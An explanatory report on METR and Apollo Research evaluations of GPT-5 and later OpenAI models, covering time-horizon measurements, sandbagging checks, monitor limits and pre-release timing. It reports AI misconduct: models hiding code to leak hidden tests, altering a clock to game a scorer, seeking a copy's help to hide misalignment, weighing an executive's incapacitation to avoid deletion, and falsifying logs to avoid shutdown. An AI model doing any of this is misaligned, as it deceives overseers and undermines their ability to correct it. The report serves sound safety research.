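METR's tests could not reliably show that a model had reached a time horizon of 40 hours. In November 2025, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best performance by any real agent on each task. The result was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours with the larger suite were unreliable.

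A month later, cheating made the problem much worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

Sol's 50% horizon therefore ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on whether METR counted the cheating as failure or success. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve beyond the data. Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

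None of these ways of handling cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. For rogue replication, though, the ability to find and exploit a bug is arguably part of what METR needs to measure, since a model trying to evade shutdown would have no reason to follow a task's rules. METR also thinks that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

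## Whether GPT-5 was hiding its abilities from METR

METR's argument about GPT-5 relies largely on what the model failed to do, so METR needed some reason to believe that the failures were genuine. A model can fake a low score on a software task more easily than a high one, because it only has to fail on purpose. To get a high score, it has to do the work or cheat in a way that METR might notice. Testing GPT-5 on more tasks of the same kind would not have shown whether the failures were genuine, since a model that was holding back could hold back on those too.

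The worry that GPT-5 hid its abilities from METR is reasonable, because Apollo Research found that the model underperformed on purpose in a test that gave it a reason to. METR's software tasks give a model no obvious reason to underperform, but it might still do so if, for example, it expected its developer to restrict it for scoring too well.

METR therefore also relied on GPT-5's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's answers about training. METR wrote in its progress report for that summer that an AI review of the traces helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. It also wrote that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made it more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the results of the trace review were misleading. The traces would therefore be weaker evidence if OpenAI's answers were wrong.

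### What METR found in the traces

A model that sandbags on a coding task may introduce a plausible bug or give up early, leaving nothing suspicious in its code. If its intention is visible anywhere, it is probably in the reasoning trace. OpenAI said it let some outside assessors read traces partly because sandbagging or scheming might be visible only there.

According to the system card, METR reviewed 789 runs with a monitor based on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that predates GPT-5. The monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

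METR's staff also read traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. Besides the run in which it correctly named METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, OpenAI mentions others in which it guessed the wrong evaluation or organisation.

A model needs to recognise tests if it is going to underperform only in tests, and GPT-5 could recognise them at least some of the time (Apollo later measured how often it reasoned about being evaluated). This doesn't show that GPT-5 was sandbagging, since a model that knows it is being tested might instead try harder or pay more attention to what it expects the scorer to check. By November 2025, METR expected that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would find it relatively easy to identify a METR task. Because METR could not argue that GPT-5 had no opportunity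 to sandbag, it had to argue that GPT-5 had not done so or could not have done so well.

### What a clean result is worth

OpenAI's system card gives no figure for how often the o4-mini monitor would have caught sandbagging. The nearest figure is from November, when METR reported that a different monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of a set of artificial examples.

If the o4-mini monitor was equally good and its misses were independent, it would miss a single sandbagged run 21% of the time, two out of two about 4% of the time, and three out of three less than 1% of the time. A model would have to sandbag in far more than three runs to lower its time horizon by much. On these assumptions, if the monitor flagged none of the 789 runs, that would come close to proving that GPT-5 had not done so.

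The assumption of independence is wrong, though. The monitor has a good chance of catching a model that writes "I will make a deliberate mistake here" in its trace, but if a model never states its intent, the monitor may miss the sandbagging in every run. The clean result is therefore strong evidence against sandbagging that GPT-5 spelled out, but weak evidence against unstated sandbagging.

The artificial examples spelled out the sandbagging. METR (2025) collected them in MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts built to test its monitors. METR had found no serious cases of natural sandbagging in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or imitate a weaker model. Claude kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made detection trivial, so METR had a second model edit the traces, changing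 "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR acknowledged that the examples were often obvious and that a model might sandbag more subtly.

The detection rate also depends on how many false alarms METR is willing to check. The MALT write-up gives a detection rate of 78% when the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, about as many as METR's staff could review during an evaluation. That would be about 39 false alarms in a set of 789 runs.

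o4-mini was a worse monitor than GPT-5, at least for reward hacking. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, o4-mini scored between 0.8 and 0.9, against 0.96 for the best monitor. In one run, METR asked an agent to speed up a program, and the agent instead altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real elapsed time. The o4-mini monitor gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not been "mocking timers", although the altered clock was plainly visible in the agent's code.

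So 79% probably overstates how well the monitor that METR used on GPT-5 would catch even crude sandbagging, and we can infer very little from it about subtle sandbagging. METR concluded that transcript monitoring "should likely not be relied on to catch sandbagging", even with access to reasoning traces. A model that sandbags skilfully could look just like a weaker model in any one transcript. To catch it, an evaluator might have to compare its performance across many tasks and look for unexplained gaps.

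Elaborate plans may be easier to detect, because a model may be unable to carry them out without writing down some of its reasoning. METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to tell that it was using one. Convincing sandbagging seems likely to take reasoning too, since the model has to recognise the test, decide how badly to do and fail believably. In the MALT experiments, monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging when METR hid the traces from them, so the traces contained useful evidence.

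OpenAI has since published results consistent with this. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. The section OpenAI added to the GPT-5 system card in April 2026 applies tests of this kind to GPT-5, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. On average, monitors could infer more from GPT-5's reasoning traces than from o3's.

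GPT-5 also had little ability to change how it reasoned when a user told it to. OpenAI has pointed out that evaluations could overestimate the safety of a model that can reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is watching. Changing its reasoning on request differs somewhat from disguising it unprompted, but these results still make hidden sandbagging by GPT-5 look less likely than METR had grounds to think in August 2025.

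### Traces that METR could not easily read

METR also had trouble interpreting some of GPT-5's reasoning traces. According to a commentary that quotes METR's report at length, METR found that most of the reasoning was in readable, if abbreviated, English, but some traces were "not straightforwardly interpretable". METR did not know whether these contained important reasoning, or whether someone could make sense of them with more effort. It warned that a model able to reason in inscrutable language could plan sabotage without being easily detected, and said that the behaviour "merits close observation".

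Passages like these weaken the review of 789 runs, because a monitor may not flag a plan it cannot understand. MALT offers partial reassurance. METR had a model make the traces in its dataset harder to follow, for instance by being vague, switching between languages or adding irrelevant musings, and the monitors did about as well as before. But METR had told the model to preserve the content, so the intention to sabotage was still there in strange wording. Traces that gave words private meanings, or left out the crucial step, would be a harder test.

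OpenAI's card says that METR found "limited evidence of sandbagging or obfuscation" in the traces. A reader would naturally take this to mean that METR could read the traces and saw little wrong. That is mostly true, but METR also found some traces hard to interpret and thought that people should keep an eye on them. The text of the card does not mention this, and it is probably the most important of METR's known findings about the traces that OpenAI left out.

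Three months later, METR found similar language in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though possibly less of it. The sample was much smaller, at 81 transcripts from two versions of the model. METR read 30 by hand and ran its GPT-5-based monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged 7 runs for sandbagging, and METR's reviewers judged all 7 false alarms. METR said it could not draw confident conclusions from so few transcripts.

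METR published two examples of the odd language. In one, the model considers reusing known solutions to some programming problems and worries that a few might be invalid because of "code illusions". In the other, a fictional executive who is about to delete the model is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model wonders in clipped fragments whether the deletion would stop if he were incapacitated. The model did not cancel the emergency services in any of its ten runs of this scenario. A patient reader can follow both passages, so they show roughly what METR meant by "non-standard language" but not how hard the worst of GPT-5's traces were to read.

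### What OpenAI assured METR

METR's second kind of evidence came from OpenAI. The card lists three assumptions that METR considered important to its assessment, each with summarised examples of what OpenAI told it. These assurances cover different possible failures:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement | What would fail if the statement were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage GPT-5 to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | METR would have measured a weakened model, and someone who reversed the suppression would have a stronger one |
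| | There was no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | GPT-5 might have learned to leave its plans out of the traces, and the clean review of 789 runs would mean little |
| GPT-5's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not a large jump over existing models | The capabilities METR measured fit the trend in effective training compute | The model might be much stronger than its scores, and METR would lose a check that does not depend on the model's honesty |
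| | There was no particular reason to expect the traces to be less monitorable than METR would assume | METR would have put too much trust in its monitor and in its own reading |
| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results | OpenAI might have seen GPT-5 do things that METR thought were beyond it |
| | No known elicitation techniques or internal tools drastically improve performance | METR would have tested a poorly equipped model, and OpenAI's staff could get much more out of it |

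Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, better tools or further training. With poor elicitation, METR could have underestimated GPT-5's abilities even if the model was not hiding them.

The statement about training compute is unusual because it gives METR an outside check on the scores. Developers can roughly predict a model's capabilities from its training compute and the efficiency of their methods. If GPT-5 had scored far below OpenAI's prediction, that would have been a warning sign. A sandbagging model could have passed this check only if it failed by just enough to land on the trend, or if OpenAI's prediction was also too low. Outsiders can compare GPT-5's time horizon with those of earlier models, but OpenAI had not published the figures needed to repeat this check.

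Several of OpenAI's statements are narrower than the assumptions they support. OpenAI ruled out "direct" training pressure, "known" contrary evidence and any "particular reason" to distrust the traces. These statements could all be true even if there were a problem nobody at OpenAI had noticed. The card describes them as summarised examples, so METR presumably saw more than OpenAI printed.

In its November report, METR wrote that it had "not independently verified" the equivalent assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was assuming that they were true. According to the report, METR sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later.

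In August, OpenAI said that it knew of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. It changed this assurance for Codex-Max, saying instead that it had shared any such techniques with METR. The new assurance could be true even if such techniques exist, but it is arguably more useful because METR can try them.

METR also added two assumptions in November. One was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence-gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. The other was that the assumptions behind METR's 20-hour projection for OpenAI's next models were reasonable. For instance, METR had guessed that OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days before release. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information relevant to its assumptions, which METR said made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Because the public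 cannot see this information, it has to trust METR's reading of it in addition to trusting OpenAI.

### How an honest assurance can be wrong

OpenAI could be honestly mistaken about one of these assurances. In 2026 it disclosed that, while training some of its later models, it had accidentally let graders see the models' reasoning traces. A grader here is an AI model that scores another model's work, and training uses those scores as rewards. If a grader lowers a score because of what is in the trace, the model may learn to write a different trace without changing what it does. OpenAI discovered the mistake only after it built an automated system to scan its past training runs for this kind of error.

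The details come from Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, in which the AI safety organisation assessed a draft of OpenAI's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for several of its models. The OpenAI models named in the review came after gpt-5-thinking, so none of this shows that the assurance about GPT-5 was false. But before the scan, someone at OpenAI could have given the same assurance about GPT-5.4 Thinking in good faith.

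Redwood thought the mistake had probably done little harm. OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that Redwood would otherwise have had about the news. Redwood put the chance that the affected models had learned not to mention power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at around 3%. It could not put the figure much lower because the effect on each run might be too small for OpenAI's tests to detect but still add up over a very large amount of training. OpenAI regards the scale of that training as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot work out how large the total effect might be.

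Redwood also argued that other causes of unreliable traces could matter more than this one. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on the old models' flaws. Rewarding a model only for its final answers can also change how it reasons. Neither would clearly count as "direct" pressure on the traces, so METR could be reading unreliable traces even if OpenAI kept to the wording of its promise.

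### Whether evidence from OpenAI should count

Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that greater access and better evaluation science had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", and that OpenAI deserved credit for sharing sensitive information. In the system card, METR similarly says that the background information gave it much higher confidence in its conclusions than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations.

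Her case makes sense if the alternative is to test a model through the same interface as any customer, with no access to its traces and no answers from its developer. Specific questions are also harder to evade than a general request for reassurance. If OpenAI had declined to say whether it had trained on the traces, METR would have known to worry about that. And if OpenAI had knowingly given a false answer, many of its employees could have noticed.

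OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5, yet it also supplied much of the evidence that METR's results could be trusted. That evidence concerned the points METR was least able to check, such as what had happened during training. In a note to its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also had to approve before publication, METR warned readers not to interpret the work as robust formal oversight.

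How convincing the assurances are depends on what the reader already believes about OpenAI. Redwood Research's review found OpenAI's account of the grading mistake very reasonable if one assumed the best about whatever OpenAI had not shared, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to persuade. The checklist should likewise reassure readers who think that OpenAI's staff were honest and knew what had happened in training. Readers who doubt either can rely only on what METR could observe for itself.

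When GPT-5 was released, Barnes said that AI developers were not on track to "safely handle" models that could do tasks lasting several days, which were then expected within a couple of years.

### Why faking the result would have been hard

METR relied both on not having caught GPT-5 faking its results and on its belief that doing so robustly and strategically, without detection, was probably well beyond current models. GPT-5 could have done it only if there had been an unlikely jump in its capabilities, in the tools and opportunities available to it, or in how far its real reasoning differed from its reasoning traces.

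The curve METR fitted to GPT-5's results gives a sense of what the deception would have involved. Imagine a model with a true 50% time horizon of 40 hours, METR's level of concern, and a curve of the same slope as GPT-5's. To pass itself off as GPT-5, it would have had to fail on purpose at these rates:

| Length of task for a human | True success rate | Success rate to imitate | Share of successes to throw away |
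|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 67% | 30% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 92% | 50% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 79% | 26% | 67% |

To hide its abilities, GPT-5 would have had to fail more often as the tasks got longer, in separate runs with no memory of one another, and make each failure look natural. It could not always identify the evaluation correctly. But it would not have needed to calculate any of these percentages. It could have followed a simple rule, such as acting like a slightly better version of o3, and that might have produced the right pattern. This would still require a good sense of what o3 could do, but it makes hiding less far-fetched than the table suggests.

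How models behave outside tests is probably better evidence than the trace review. If GPT-5 had been sandbagging only when it recognised a test, people should have found it more capable in ordinary work than its scores suggested. METR had found roughly the reverse, that agents, including GPT-5, were less capable in real-world settings than their scores suggested. In November METR added that, despite the broad use of similar systems, it knew of no incident in which an agent had tried to hide its general software abilities.

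METR also cited Codex-Max's improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs. METR expected this test to closely resemble tasks that OpenAI had used in training. A model would have lost rewards for deliberately failing such tasks, so training should have discouraged it from doing so.

METR nonetheless acknowledged that it had not used rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and that it believed a sufficiently capable model could intentionally undermine the evaluation. OpenAI included this admission in the system card. METR expected to need much more rigorous methods as models approached dangerous levels of capability, perhaps including more targeted evaluations and stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a particular kind of task. Rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks it had been failing on purpose pushes it to reveal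 what it can do.

By June 2026, METR had a different reason to be wary of a clean result. OpenAI had again given it raw reasoning traces and answers to a questionnaire, this time for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could catch such behaviour, partly because it did not train against the traces. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thought that pre-release testing could not distinguish a better-behaved model from one that was better at hiding misbehaviour, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

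## METR's warning that a test before release comes too late

METR also warned that its evaluation of GPT-5 came too late, a problem that access to more reasoning traces would not have fixed. OpenAI reports this warning at the end of METR's part of the system card. If METR had found a significant risk of the kinds it was looking for, the best time to act would have passed before it received access. These risks come from OpenAI's own use of the model and from theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), both of which can happen before release.

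### What can go wrong before release

Seven months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. It accepted that such testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, and for some dangers from AI, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But before release, a thief could steal a powerful model, or an employee could secretly misuse it. An AI agent working inside the company could also sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, possibly even during training.

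The risk of theft is the hardest of these to end. If a test goes badly, the developer can stop using the model internally, which ends the risk of misuse by employees. But the risk of theft remains as long as the developer keeps the weights, even if no one uses them.

Suppose METR had found that GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers tenfold. OpenAI could have cancelled the release, but its own researchers might already have been using the model, and the weights would have been just as attractive to a thief. The finding would still have been useful, since OpenAI could have restricted internal access, tightened security or deleted the model. METR claimed only that the finding would have come later than ideal.

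METR had already given this warning in a note on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025. METR (2025) wrote that evaluations before release do not address the risks of internal use.

A later incident showed that a model can do damage before its release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), OpenAI was still testing its models for safety in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but an evaluation that began after those tests would have come too late to prevent it.

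### The fourth conclusion and "incremental development"

If METR tests a model only when it is nearly finished, a finding that this model is safe is little evidence that the next one, which the company may already be training, is safe. METR therefore wanted its conclusions to cover some further development. Its fourth conclusion was that the other three held with some margin and would probably still hold after "incremental development" beyond GPT-5. OpenAI could then train a somewhat better model and use it internally with some outside evidence that doing so was safe.

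The card's example of incremental development is an improvement "projected to be no greater than" the one from o3 to GPT-5. In November 2025 METR gave a slightly different definition, which also required no meaningful change in the model's architecture or affordances (the tools and opportunities available to it) that affected risk.

OpenAI left this extra condition out of the fourth conclusion. A new model might be only slightly better at software than GPT-5 but do most of its reasoning in a form nobody could read. It would fall within the range described in the card but outside METR's, and METR would have good reason to want a new evaluation.

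Both versions define the safe range by how much better the new model is, which nobody can measure until the model exists. By then the company may be using it. METR acknowledged this problem in a footnote in November and said it would in future define such ranges by inputs, such as calendar time or increases in computing power, "to avoid circularity".

Still, METR's fourth conclusion made a claim that could have been false, namely that a model one step better than GPT-5 would be too weak for the catastrophes METR had considered. The word "projected" in the card also helps a little, because a developer can roughly predict a model's capabilities before training it. But then the assurance is only as good as the developer's prediction, and people would most need the warning if capabilities jumped more than the developer expected.

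GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how the clause worked in practice. Its 50% time horizon was about 18% longer than GPT-5's, which was within the range because GPT-5's had been about 50% longer than o3's. METR could confirm this only by testing the new model. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was more than three times GPT-5's on METR's larger set of tasks, even when METR counted every detected case of cheating as a failure. That increase was much larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so OpenAI had left the range within eleven months. The fourth conclusion gave no date by which to expect this.

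### The forecast that replaced it

In its November report, METR tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the next six months. It started with Codex-Max's time horizon and extended the past trend:

1. METR drew many random samples from its data. From each, it estimated Codex-Max's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.
2. It started the growth 60 days before Codex-Max's release, in case OpenAI had already had a similarly capable model in internal use by then.
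3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a level that only one sample in forty exceeded.

The projection in each sample amounts to this:

```
H(d) = h × 2^((d + 60) / D)
```

Here *H(d)* is the projected horizon *d* days after the release, *h* is the sample's estimate of Codex-Max's horizon, and *D* is the horizon's doubling time in days.

METR's worst case was a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To see where a number like this comes from, one can put some of METR's estimates into the formula. METR had previously found a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. For mid-April, these give:

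| Codex-Max's horizon at release | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (central estimate) | 5.3 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (top of the interval) | 11.4 hours | 19 hours |

The worst case was thus much higher than the figure you get by extending the trend from the central estimate. It was below the bottom-right figure because few samples would combine such a high starting point with such fast growth. The 60-day allowance also raises every projection by about 40% if the doubling time is four months.

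METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would also give a limit below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a catastrophe. It had little direct evidence about tasks of that length, but it ran GPT-5 and Codex-Max on two software projects it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The projects were a text-based adventure game and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. Each model failed all five attempts at both projects.

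The forecast also depended heavily on the trend continuing. METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, and it had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months. METR had allowed for errors in its measurements and in the past growth rate, but not for the possibility that growth would speed up, so the 97.5th percentile did not mean a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below the line.

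This is still an improvement on the fourth conclusion, because a six-month forecast expires. Some of the circularity remains, since outsiders may not learn that the trend has broken until they test the model that broke it. OpenAI could find out sooner because it knows its own plans and results, and METR said it hoped to work with developers to catch trend breaks early.

### How the forecast compares with later results

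The forecast seems to have held for the OpenAI models METR measured in those six months, although the evidence has gaps. METR added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its public results in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in April. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours only in May, along with a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that none of the three OpenAI models measured above 16 hours, let alone 20.

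METR had not published a horizon for the next model, GPT-5.5, but there is some reason to think it would have been a harder test of the forecast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on hacking tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than this trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. Hacking is only part of what METR tests, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 would have exceeded METR's limit.

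GPT-5.6 Sol came out about five weeks after the six months ended. Its time horizon was below the worst case for April under METR's standard scoring, but far above even the 20-hour limit under the other ways of handling its cheating. The result therefore doesn't show whether the forecast was sound.

The measurements are also on slightly different scales, because METR (2026) had switched to its larger set of tasks in January. A forecast made with the new tasks would probably have had a higher worst case.

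### What OpenAI did with the warning

OpenAI's system card includes METR's warning, the reason for it, and METR's view that these assessments should happen before or during training. OpenAI did not respond to the warning in the card and does not appear to have responded publicly since. Readers of the card therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI agreed with METR, or how long its staff had been using GPT-5 before METR received access.

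OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses part of the problem. Its Critical threshold applies even during development, so OpenAI is supposed to notice the most dangerous capabilities before any test at release. But under the framework OpenAI decides when to run this earlier check, whereas METR wanted outside experts to scrutinise how developers handle such risks.

METR's next evaluation for OpenAI also came shortly before release. METR received an early version of Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, 15 days before its report came out, whereas it had spent three weeks on GPT-5. OpenAI provided another version on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that this was the final one. On 12 November, it told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run the tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically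 takes at least one to two weeks, so the schedule left very little time to deal with problems. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had only days to respond before the planned release.

In its assurances about Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR more about the period before release. In 2026 it went further and let METR study internal models at times not tied to a release.

### From single models to whole companies

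METR announced in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it would periodically assess each company as a whole, instead of focusing on a single model, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR credits the GPT-5 evaluation with inspiring this change.

The first of these exercises ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and produced METR's findings on rogue deployments. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and told it how fast progress was going. METR could therefore examine models during internal use, when the risks in its warning arise.

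For risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), METR considers this approach much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the wider access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

But periodic assessments can also be late. METR published its findings on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and it expected the risk to grow substantially within months. According to METR's list, its second exercise ran from August to October 2026, so the Hugging Face break-in in July happened between the two. A company could also start using a much stronger model the day after an assessment ended. More frequent exercises would help, but they would take more staff time at METR and the companies, and any company was free to withdraw from the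 first exercise partway through.

METR has also placed people inside companies for short periods. One of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal AI agents, and METR published the work in March 2026. In October it published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests can find weaknesses in the safeguards a company relies on before a release. METR still evaluates individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and has always regarded testing before release as necessary but not enough.

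The advantage of seeing internal models became clearer in November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks of research into AI development at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

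METR had excluded this sort of trend break from its forecast for OpenAI, though this one concerns another company and a different measure. It was also hard to see from outside. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. He thinks the results from unreleased models made that argument untenable.

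METR had this access, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers speed up too.

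The 60 days that METR had allowed for unreleased models would have been too short for one of the models it examined in the Anthropic study. That model had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, more than three months later.

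## How often GPT-5 acted covertly in Apollo's tests

Apollo Research tested how readily GPT-5 would deceive someone when deception helped with a task. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5 did so in about 4% of runs, and Apollo later lowered the figure to about 2.5%. Both figures are averages over situations that Apollo invented, and GPT-5's results varied so much between tests that the average is a poor guide to any single one.

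### The tests and the original rates

OpenAI reports at least 4,600 runs across 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, or about 177 runs per evaluation if Apollo spread them evenly.

An action counts as covert only if it is deliberate, which is hard to establish from behavior alone. A model that reports the wrong temperature may be lying or may have misread the sensor. Apollo's rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning traces helped it tell the difference. In the runs that Apollo counted as covert, GPT-5 reasoned deceptively before it acted, so most of them were probably not honest mistakes.

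The two sets of results are:

| | o3 | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 8% | 4% | 28% |
| Apollo's later account | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |

The last column only partly shows how GPT-5 would behave without its safety training. In many of these tests, the instructions give the model a goal that honesty would hinder, so some of the 28% is probably the helpful-only version's obedience. The figure does show that the model was able to deceive in these environments, so the ordinary GPT-5's low rate was not just due to a lack of ability.

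### Why Apollo lowered its figures

Apollo Research attributes the lower figures to a stricter definition of covert action in one environment, the Impossible Coding Task. Under the new definition, GPT-5's rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%.

A definition could matter this much when a task has no honest solution, because a grader could count some runs either way. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the later model GPT-5.2, describes a borderline case. When given coding tasks that did not match the codebase it was working in, the model tended to write the missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI called this arguably benign, because the model was making a good-faith attempt and not falsely claiming success. In OpenAI's own test of coding tasks with an obstacle that the model cannot remove, GPT-5 was deceptive 17% of the time, which is between Apollo's two figures for its impossible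 task.

Apollo's later rates are averages over 24 environments. If each counts equally, the new definition lowers GPT-5's average by:

```
(57 − 2.1) / 24 ≈ 2.3 percentage points
```

That is almost as large as the new average and larger than the fall Apollo reported, which was 1.5 points, from 3.97% to 2.46%. If Apollo had averaged the same 24 environments both times and changed nothing else, its original figure would have been about 4.75%.

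The two documents therefore probably average over different sets of tests, or weight them differently. OpenAI describes its figure as a share of trajectories (runs). If that figure pools all the runs, an evaluation with few runs affects it less than it would affect an average across environments. Apollo and OpenAI also seem to use the word "environment" differently, since Apollo's 24 environments are much closer in number to the card's 26 evaluations than to its 180 environments.

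The other two columns of the table are also hard to explain by one environment alone. o3's average fell by almost three points, so its rate on the impossible task would have had to drop by about 70 points to account for the whole change. This is possible, since o3 was deceptive in 47% of OpenAI's impossible coding tasks and may well have been deceptive more often in Apollo's. The helpful-only version's average did not fall, so either the new definition made little difference to that model or some other change cancelled out its effect.

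OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), about a joint project with Apollo, gives a third covert-action rate for o3. The rate is 13%, again on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. o3 therefore has published rates of 13%, 8% and 5.12% from tests that appear to be closely related.

The revision had less effect on the comparison between GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5's rate was about half of o3's in the card and 48% of it after the revision. Both models faced the same tests and definition each time, so a definition that is too loose or too strict should affect the ratio less than it affects either rate. But the ratio depends on which tests Apollo included, and in at least one of them GPT-5 did much worse than o3.

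### Falsifying a log

In the Log Falsification evaluation, Apollo gives the model one tool that takes a measurement and another that reports it to an auditor. Apollo then checks whether the model misreports the measurement to stop regulators from shutting the organisation down.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also sets a goal. In one version the goal is weak, such as keeping an aircraft in service. In the other, Apollo adds a "goal nudge" telling the model that this is its only goal and the sole measure of its success. Apollo Research reports these results:

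| | o3 | GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal: reported a false value | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Weak goal: doubled down when audited | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong goal: reported a false value | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Strong goal: doubled down when audited | 1% | 18% | 99% |

All the percentages are shares of all runs, so when GPT-5 had a strong goal, it stood by its false report in roughly six of every seven runs in which it had made one. The audit gave the model a chance to correct the first report, which makes that report harder to dismiss as a slip.

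The 3% figure probably rests on only a few lies. If this evaluation was of average size, GPT-5 would have lied in about six runs with a weak goal. The exact percentage is therefore too imprecise to carry much weight, but GPT-5 did lie, under an instruction that a real developer could easily write.

When given a strong goal, GPT-5 typically reasoned that the goal in the system prompt overrode its default policy of honesty. When it stayed honest, it had often worked through the priorities OpenAI has set for its models and concluded that it should not deceive. Whether it lied therefore seems to have depended largely on how it ranked the developer's instruction against OpenAI's rules.

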